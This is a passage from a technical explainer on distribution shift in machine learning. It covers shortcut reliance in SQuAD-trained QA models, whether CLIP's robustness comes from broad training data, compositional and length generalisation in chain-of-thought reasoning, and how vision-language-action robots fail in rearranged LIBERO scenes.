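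Shifted tests also differ in how well they expose shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a passage from a text. They tested for five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it is close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

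They then ranked the models by their reliance on shortcuts and by their score on each test. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Test used for the ranking | Agreement with shortcut ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
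| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (source) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five shifted tests, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, agreed with the shortcut ranking much less than the ordinary source test, SQuAD, did. That comparison favours SQuAD, because the team measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions too. A model that does well on the questions a shortcut can't solve will tend to have both a higher SQuAD score and a smaller drop. But this can't explain why the other three shifted tests agreed with the ranking so much better than these two.

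A test set can agree well with the overall ranking of models and still put the wrong model first. NewsQA has a $\tau$ of 0.75, yet picking the model with the highest NewsQA or NaturalQuestions score can select one that relies on shortcuts 23% more.

A shifted test may miss a shortcut because the shortcut works there too. To check this, Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each of the other datasets and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. The average drop in accuracy was 3.2% for the model trained on SQuAD, 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA exposed them better than any other test. The team suspects that the unusual text format in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more, since a model can lose points there just by handling the format badly.

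## Whether pretrained image models are robust or have already seen the shift

A test made of sketches is a clear shift for a classifier trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but it may not be one for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them drawings. CLIP, the pair of networks that matches images with captions, did far better on such tests than earlier models when OpenAI introduced it in 2021. Researchers have since tried to find out whether CLIP can cope with unfamiliar kinds of image or had already seen the kinds in these tests during training.

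### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a direction in a space the two encoders share. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes 32,768 image–text pairs and compares every image with every text, about a billion combinations. It uses a contrastive loss to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others.

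CLIP classifies a photograph by the same kind of comparison:

1. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog".
2. The text encoder turns each text into an embedding $g_k$, where $k$ is the class.
3. The image encoder turns the photograph $x$ into an embedding $z$.
4. CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between $z$ and every $g_k$ and multiplies it by a scale $s$ learned in training.
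5. A softmax function converts the results into probabilities, and the most probable class is the answer.

If all embeddings have length one, the cosine similarity is the product $z\cdot g_k$, and the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s\,z\cdot g_k)}{\sum_j\exp(s\,z\cdot g_j)}.$$

Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "dog", 0.25 for "wolf" and 0.20 for "car". With $s=100$, the largest value the developers allowed, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%, so small differences in similarity can produce a confident answer.

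CLIP uses text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier, so it can build a new classifier from any list of names without labelled images. An ordinary ImageNet model can predict only ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shifted test set, made of video frames, has the class "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score ImageNet models on it, researchers combine the predictions for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", whereas CLIP can use the word "person". According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets. Some of CLIP's advantage on those sets therefore comes from a better list of names rather than from better recognition of unusual images.

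### The result of 2021

The CLIP paper compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet-trained models on seven shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet model, made five times as many mistakes on the seven sets as on ImageNet itself. All the CLIP models did much better on the shifted sets than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, and they reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

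The seven sets consist of newly collected images, so the 75% figure does not cover artificial corruptions such as added noise. CLIP has no protection against adversarial changes. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) attacked a CLIP model by changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.4% to zero.

CLIP's developers also repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while designing it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. These checks could have inflated CLIP's scores somewhat, but they do not fully explain a gain this large and consistent.

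### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | None |
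| Captions in training | Training on the same images with and without captions | None |
| Text prompts in use | Over a hundred variations of the prompts | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images | Little or none |
| Choice of training images | Photographs from Flickr instead of ImageNet | Large |

To test the effect of the captions, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that much of ImageNet came from. They then trained a CLIP model on these images with the text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with ImageNet's labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between source and target accuracy, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The models were weak, and the best CLIP version reached only 31.5% accuracy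 on ImageNet. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the CLIP models more accurate but no more robust.

A second experiment kept the varied images but removed most of the language. The team started with an image encoder trained on 14.8 million Flickr photographs without their captions, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then labeled 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and used these to train an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the classifier was almost as accurate and about as robust while using hardly any language.

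Some prompts seemed to make CLIP more robust, but only because they lowered its accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, since a shift doesn't make random guesses less accurate.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images account for nearly all of the gain. They think captions help indirectly, by letting developers assemble a varied collection without labeling it consistently. But these experiments compared whole collections, so they don't show whether variety in general made CLIP robust or whether its training data happened to contain sketches and paintings like those in the tests.

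### Removing close copies

A supposedly new test set can be contaminated in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test images themselves or close copies. In domain contamination, they contain other images of the same kind, such as different sketches when the test set consists of sketches.

The CLIP paper checked 35 datasets for test images that also appeared in the training data. The median share of test images with a detected copy was 2.2%. These copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. The developers could not check how many copies their detector had missed among the 400 million training images. Comparing accuracy on copied and uncopied test images is also unreliable when the two groups differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, many of the "copies"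 were black frames, and CLIP did about 20 points worse on the copied examples.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a stronger test in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They retrained CLIP without the training images that most closely resembled the test images. They started with LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, reduced it to 200 million images by removing internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that ImageNet image was. The remaining training set was therefore no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They did the same for five other test sets.

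| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images close to any of the six sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

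A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% without the similar images, so it kept roughly 85% of its lead over such a model.

Similarity to the training data does affect whether a model recognises an individual image. The original LAION model recognised 35% of the test sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69% of those with near-exact duplicates. Part of this difference may arise because common objects are easier to recognise and are also drawn more often.

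Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that their method leaves many sketches in the training data. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the method deletes very similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats. They did not try to remove all sketches, partly because it is unclear whether some images, such as tattoos, count as sketches.

### Removing the whole style

Several members of the same team took on that task a year later. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions have simplified or flat texture, as most drawings and paintings do. The ambiguous group included collages and images that were mainly text.

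They trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the 200 million LAION images, keeping only those classified with high confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images were of the wrong kind.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

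| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The random sample is an imperfect comparison because it also contained the ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of LAION. The training sets in the last two rows avoid this problem by combining only natural images and renditions. Accuracy still rose to over 40%, so the renditions themselves caused the increase.

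Even the 17.8% may overstate how well CLIP handles a style missing from its training data. LAION-Natural probably contains some renditions, because in a separate sample of LAION images, about 5% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were not.

The gap remained when the team repeated the comparison with training sets of between 4 million and 57 million images. At every size, the models trained on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as the mixed-data models on most rendition sets. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on about seven times as much data as the largest of these training sets, so applying the result to it requires extrapolation, but the ratio showed no sign of improving as the training sets grew.

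The earlier training set still contained many drawings, which explains the apparent conflict between this result and the earlier one, in which CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on that set, from which the 2023 study had removed images close to any of the six tests. They found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were renditions, and CLIP could learn from these what drawings look like. In covariate-shift terms, drawings were still inside the support of the source after the close copies were removed, whereas nearly all drawings are outside the support of LAION-Natural.

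CLIP can therefore recognise a drawing unlike any in its training data, provided that the data includes plenty of other drawings, so its accuracy on sketches is not just memorisation. But this is ordinary generalisation within a familiar domain. A test of robustness to a new style is supposed to measure whether a model can recognise objects in a style it wasn't trained on, which is harder.

### Measuring the gain with two source tests

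Shi and colleagues object to how earlier studies measured CLIP's gain. Those studies calculated effective robustness with ImageNet as the source test for every model. ImageNet is the right source for a model trained on it, but CLIP learned from other data.

The choice of source test can change which model looks more robust. In an invented example, a model trained on ImageNet scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on a test set of Flickr photographs. A model trained on Flickr photographs scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on the Flickr test. Both score 45% on the target. If ImageNet is the source test, the Flickr model looks more robust because it reaches the same target accuracy from a much lower starting point. If the Flickr test is the source, the ranking reverses.

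The same reversal occurred with real models. Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the target. The YFCC models were generally ahead when the source test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were mostly ahead when it came from YFCC.

Their solution is to predict target accuracy from both source tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the prediction is

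$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

where the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from a regression over many models. This replaces the line with a plane. The table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four targets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Training data | Number of models | ImageNet as the only source test | ImageNet and LAION source tests |
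|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Mixtures of both | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

The average gain of the LAION models disappears, and the predictions become much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in transformed target accuracy, and the two source accuracies together explained 98%.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because adding a variable to a regression can't worsen its fit to the models used to calculate it, and those included the LAION models. A fairer check uses models left out of the regression. For LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, the average gain fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. The second source test therefore explains most of the gain for new models too, although they still did 7.5 points better than predicted on ImageNet-R.

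Two other kinds of model kept larger gains. SLIP adds image-only training to CLIP's usual method, and SLIP models trained on YFCC kept an average gain of 3.2 points. WiSE-FT, which combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, kept an average gain of 4.7 points on LAION-trained models, with a gain of 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these gains, which varied between test sets. SLIP's extra training uses altered images, and WiSE-FT edits the weights directly, so the training distribution of either model is hard to identify.

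An effective robustness of zero means that LAION models recognise sketches about as well as their accuracy on both source tests predicts, so they can still be better at it than other models. The LAION test images come from LAION, where at least 7.9% of images are renditions, so the test probably contains drawings. If so, adjusting for LAION accuracy partly adjusts for the ability to recognise drawings. This would help explain why the gain vanishes, and it fits the finding that CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends on having renditions in its training data.

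The method requires knowing what each model was trained on and, ideally, having a test set drawn from the same data. OpenAI's dataset for CLIP is private, as are the datasets for many later models. Even for LAION and YFCC, the researchers had to create labels automatically by matching captions with class names, which must have introduced some errors.

### What fine-tuning costs

Training CLIP further on labelled examples from a particular task often improves its accuracy on data from the same distribution, but can remove much of its robustness to distribution shift.

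In one experiment in the CLIP paper, the developers left the image encoder unchanged and replaced the text-based classifier with one fitted to ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. ImageNet-V2 was the only one with a clear gain. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9).

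The encoder produced the same embeddings as before, so they still contained the same information about the drawings, but the new classifier used it differently. One plausible explanation is that CLIP's embedding of "dog" has to match both photographs and drawings of dogs, because both appeared in training with captions that mentioned dogs. A classifier fitted to ImageNet only has to classify photographs, so it can rely on features that drawings lack. CLIP's developers say they have no confident explanation.

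CLIP loses robustness even when a classifier is fitted to a small amount of labelled data. A classifier fitted to 16 ImageNet examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Fitting the classifier to the full training set removed most of CLIP's effective robustness.

Chopra and colleagues measured the effect of changing the encoder too. They fine-tuned a CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and used none of the shifted data for training or choosing settings. The table compares the original model with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT and their own method, GRACE, which also trains the model to resist adversarial changes.

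| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet under attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-R. It was still a good choice for images like those in ImageNet-V2. Someone who tested only on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 would see a clear improvement and miss the losses elsewhere.

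WiSE-FT avoided most of the damage. In this test it beat ordinary fine-tuning on every unattacked set and scored only 2.5 points below the original CLIP on ImageNet-R. It did less well with ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that divides images into larger squares. With that model, WiSE-FT reached 70.2% on ImageNet, against 74.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and still lost 5 points on ImageNet-R.

An average can hide such losses. Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy outside ImageNet only slightly, from 57.4% to 57.0%. That average covers three shifted versions of ImageNet and eight other classification tasks. On ImageNet-R alone, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.5%, but a gain on ImageNet-V2 offset much of that loss in the average.

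The same results suggest that the damage depends on which features the training rewards as well as on how far the weights move. The researchers argue that a fine-tuned model has to stay close to its original weights to keep its earlier abilities. WiSE-FT changed ViT-B/32's weights by 8% of their original size and ordinary fine-tuning changed them by 38%, which fits this explanation. But GRACE changed them by only 9% and lost more accuracy on ImageNet-R than ordinary fine-tuning did.

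### Does broad data produce robustness or remove the shift?

These results have two possible interpretations. Training on varied images may teach a model more general features and so make it more robust. Alternatively, broad training data may remove the shift by bringing the target into the training distribution, leaving the model as fragile as before on new kinds of images.

CLIP's developers gave an early example suggesting that pretrained image models do well on shifted data because they have already seen similar data in training. Zero-shot CLIP recognises digitally rendered text well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test. A simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels does better. The developers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem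 of poor generalisation to unfamiliar data and instead relies on its training data being broad enough to cover everything.

The LAION-Natural experiment supports this reading for renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on tens of millions of varied photographs and describe its accuracy on renditions as similar to that of ImageNet-trained models. If variety alone produced general features, this model should have done much better.

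Some results from the same experiment favour the first reading. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain natural images, the LAION-Natural models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so renditions can't explain that gain. Models that had seen more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. The features learned from photographs were useful for the new style, but the models needed some examples of the style to use them well.

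It is harder to tell whether the gain on natural images is real robustness. ObjectNet's photographs were taken after OpenAI had assembled CLIP's training data, so that data can't contain copies of them. But the web has many photographs of objects in odd positions and against odd backgrounds, and nobody has trained CLIP on a version of LAION without them. Removing them would be difficult, because an unusual viewpoint is harder to define than a drawing. The comparisons that show this gain also use ImageNet as the only source test, a practice Shi and colleagues criticise.

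Under either reading, a model trained on broad data is the better choice for recognising sketches. But the readings lead to different expectations for kinds of image that are rare on the web, such as the output of a new medical scanner. Given the evidence on renditions, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch is a poor reason to expect success on such images. In 2021, CLIP was weak on several specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes, although such classes may also be hard to describe in a short text.

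The choice of training data still matters for newer models, as the 2026 comparison of 194 vision-language models found for reliance on shortcuts. When the developer keeps that data private, outsiders can measure a model's performance on a shifted test, but they can't investigate the cause by removing the relevant images and retraining the model, as researchers did with LAION.

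## New combinations of familiar parts in language models and robots

In a compositional shift, every part of the input appeared in training, but the combination is new. For example, a robot that has learned to rotate a carrot and push back a banana might be told to rotate the banana. In a length shift, the model has learned each kind of step but has to carry out more of them than in any training example.

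Under compositional shift, the parts lie inside the source support and the whole lies outside it. If an input consists of two parts, $a$ and $b$, then

$$p(a)>0,\qquad p(b)>0,\qquad p(a,b)=0,\qquad q(a,b)>0.$$

Collecting more data is a poor remedy because the number of combinations grows quickly with sequence length. Five operations can form 125 sequences of three steps and 1,953,125 sequences of nine. A model can handle long sequences in general only if it works out each one from the individual operations.

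The training data may not show a model how to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A robot that has only rotated carrots and pushed back bananas could have learned to perform the skill named in the instruction or the skill that goes with the object. Both rules fit all of its training data, but they lead to different actions when someone asks it to rotate a banana.

### Where step-by-step reasoning failed

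In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how well this works on new combinations. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

The models learned two operations. "Advance" replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem named two operations, and the models had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. On combinations from training, every response was entirely correct. The table shows the results on new combinations.

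| Combinations in training | New combination | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move–move | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except advance–advance | Advance–advance | 100% | 0.01% |
| Advance–move only | Move–advance | 0% | 100% |
| Move–advance only | Advance–move | 0% | 100% |

Models that had never seen "advance" twice in a row took the first step correctly but then applied "move", following the most similar combination they knew, advance–move. For APPLE, this gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, when advancing twice should return APPLE. The models with only one combination in training reached the right answer by the wrong steps, because the two operations give the same result in either order and a model could repeat the order it had learned.

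Length shifts were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained on one number of operations failed when that number changed. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data.

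The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't guarantee generalisation, but its training data were extremely narrow. For the models that failed to advance twice, every training problem that began with "advance" continued with "move". The rule "after advancing, move" fitted all of these problems, so nothing in training favoured the more general rule. The models quickly learned a missing combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training, although a model trained this way is no longer zero-shot.

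Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound. If $B$ is the largest possible loss, the target risk exceeds the average training loss by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between source and target, plus a term for sampling error. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When every test problem is a new combination, the distance is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$. Since the loss can't exceed $B$, the bound is then consistent with any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

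### When the steps carry over

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, explain how a model can succeed on a task when its training data contain the individual steps but no complete example. They treat the task as $T$ applications of one shared rule. At each step, the model reads the current state, which has to contain everything the next step needs. It then writes $k$ tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and adds them to the state. They prove that

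$$R_{\text{task}}\;\le\;\frac{B\,k}{\ln 2}\,\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i ,$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the risk on the final answer, $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ when the model starts from a correct state, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on a token. The risk on the whole task is therefore at most the sum of the risks on its steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

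The proof focuses on the first mistake in a chain, because the model works from correct states until then. If the model picks a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least $\ln 2$ on that token. Averaged over the $k$ tokens of the step, the loss is at least $(\ln 2)/k$. A model with a low average loss must therefore have a low chance of a mistake at each step, and adding up these chances over all the steps gives the bound.

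The bound is useful only when the steps are very accurate. It is below the largest possible loss only if the $R_i$ add up to less than $(\ln 2)/k$. For 50 steps of ten tokens each, the average loss per step must be below about 0.0014.

The steps themselves must also be familiar. A new combination of old steps adds nothing to the bound, but if the states in the target task differ from those in training, the bound gains an extra term for each step. This term is the largest difference between source and target risk across all predictors the learner could have chosen.

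Liang and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, with five operations on strings of symbols: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. The table shows the model's accuracy on problems of different lengths.

| Training problems | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
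| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

After training on three-step problems, the model solved most nine-step problems, but only if it wrote out the steps. It could also use an operation in long problems when that operation had appeared only in one-step training examples. When that operation was reversing, accuracy on nine-step problems was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without. Training on one-step problems alone worked much less well, probably because those examples never include a list of several remaining operations, so the states in a long problem were unlike those in training.

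Keeping track of the state mattered most on longer problems. In the full format, each step listed the current string and the remaining operations. Without this information, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but by only about one percentage point on three-step problems.

The theory also suggests why Zhao and colleagues' models failed. The models had not learned a shared rule for each step, because their second operation depended on the first as well as on the instruction. Their training covered at most three combinations of two operations, while five operations provide 125 three-step sequences. Greater variety makes it harder to succeed by memorising which operation follows which. But the studies also used different models and formats, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results comes from variety.

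### How errors add up

Even reliable steps can produce an unreliable whole. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, a 50-step task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605,$$

or 60.5%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95.1%. Without independence, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is still at most 50 × 1% = 50%. The bound by Liang and colleagues adds up step errors in the same way.

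Steps can also become less reliable as the task gets longer. The model trained on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new ones. At the same reliability per step, it would have solved about 98% of nine-step problems, which are three times as long, but it solved only 79.3%. The later steps may have been harder both because the lists of operations were longer and because repeated duplication had lengthened the strings.

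Checking can greatly reduce these losses. Suppose a checker catches every wrong step and the model retries each one once, with an independent 1% chance of error. The error rate per step falls to 0.01%, and all 50 steps succeed 99.5% of the time.

### Robots in rearranged scenes

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore score well by replaying movements it has memorised.

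Zhou and colleagues made larger changes, often by rearranging things from the training tasks. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test fell to 0% in some of the new conditions. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0, reached for an object's usual position even when it had moved, and failed completely once it was more than 0.2 units away. The stronger model π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

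One of their tests combined two tasks that a model could do separately: putting a bowl on the stove and turning on the stove. The model consistently failed when a single instruction included both. It might have failed to interpret the longer instruction, but putting the bowl on the stove also leaves the robot in a position from which it has never had to turn the stove on.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. New camera positions and new starting poses for the robot arm lowered success rates the most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera position and to 6.6% with a new starting pose. UniVLA's fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with a new camera position. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some were substantial. The camera could be up to twice as far away, or move 15 to 75 degrees around the scene.

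Some models performed better when the main camera moved because they had a second camera on the robot's wrist. In this test, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays the same when the main camera moves.

Changes can also reduce performance more together than their separate effects suggest. If one change leaves 80% of a robot's successes and another leaves 70%, the two together should leave 56%, assuming their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and found that it consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. Testing each change separately would therefore overestimate how well the robot handles several at once.

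Training on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes raised one model's success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. As with CLIP and drawings, a high score after such training doesn't show that the model can handle a new kind of change.

### Why robots ignore instructions

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm in the LIBERO-Plus tests. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues replaced the instructions with blank text. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and its success rate fell sharply only on the group with the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues got nearly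 the same movements when they used "fdsgfdsgsd" as the instruction.

The cause is a shortcut in the training data. Let $v$ be what the robot sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The best prediction from vision alone is

$$P(a\mid v)=\sum_{\ell}P(a\mid v,\ell)\,P(\ell\mid v).$$

If a scene always comes with the same instruction $\ell_v$, the sum has only one term, and

$$P(a\mid v)=P(a\mid v,\ell_v).$$

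In training, the scene reveals the task, so reading the instruction can't improve the policy's predictions. A policy that ignores language is therefore as accurate in training as one that follows it, but it does worse when someone asks for a different task in the same scene.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, add that robot data contain far more variety in images and actions than in language. A demonstration with hundreds of video frames supplies hundreds of pairs of images and actions but only one instruction. This encourages a model to learn from the images and neglect the instructions. To correct this, the same scene has to appear with different instructions, so that the model needs the words to choose between tasks. Collecting more instructions would not be enough if each scene still came with only one task.

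A real-robot experiment shows that a model may use only part of an instruction. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained robots on two skill-object pairs at a time, such as rotating a carrot and pushing back a banana, then tested them with the objects swapped. Each trial earned one point each for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task.

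| Model | Pairs from training | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

A robot that always chooses the right object but performs the wrong skill scores 33.3%, so OTTER and π0.5 learned almost nothing that transferred beyond choosing the object. They usually performed the skill paired with that object in training. The object alone determined the skill in the training data, so the models could perform the training tasks without using the rest of the instruction.

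The study's new model, w²VLA, receives the object's name and the skill as separate inputs. It first uses the name to locate the object in the image, then uses the skill to choose the movement. During training, the team hid the detailed image features half of the time to stop the model from inferring the skill from the object's appearance. Both measures were necessary in one of the four scenarios, where success on swapped pairs was 94.4% with both, 58.3% without hiding the features, and 55.6% if the model processed the skill before the location.

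This success depends on the designers' advance assumption that a skill should work the same way on different objects. When they replaced the familiar objects in one scenario with new ones, the robot still performed the requested skill every time, but it completed fewer tasks because differently shaped objects needed different movements. The experiment was also small, with 48 trials on swapped pairs for each model.

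### Progress and remaining failures in 2026

By 2026, some models did much better on LIBERO-Plus without training on its changes. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 trained on LIBERO. It succeeded in 96.8% of trials on the standard test and 80.0% on the 10,030 altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. The table compares this version with the original study's best model without extra training and with two models whose results Tsagkas and colleagues report.

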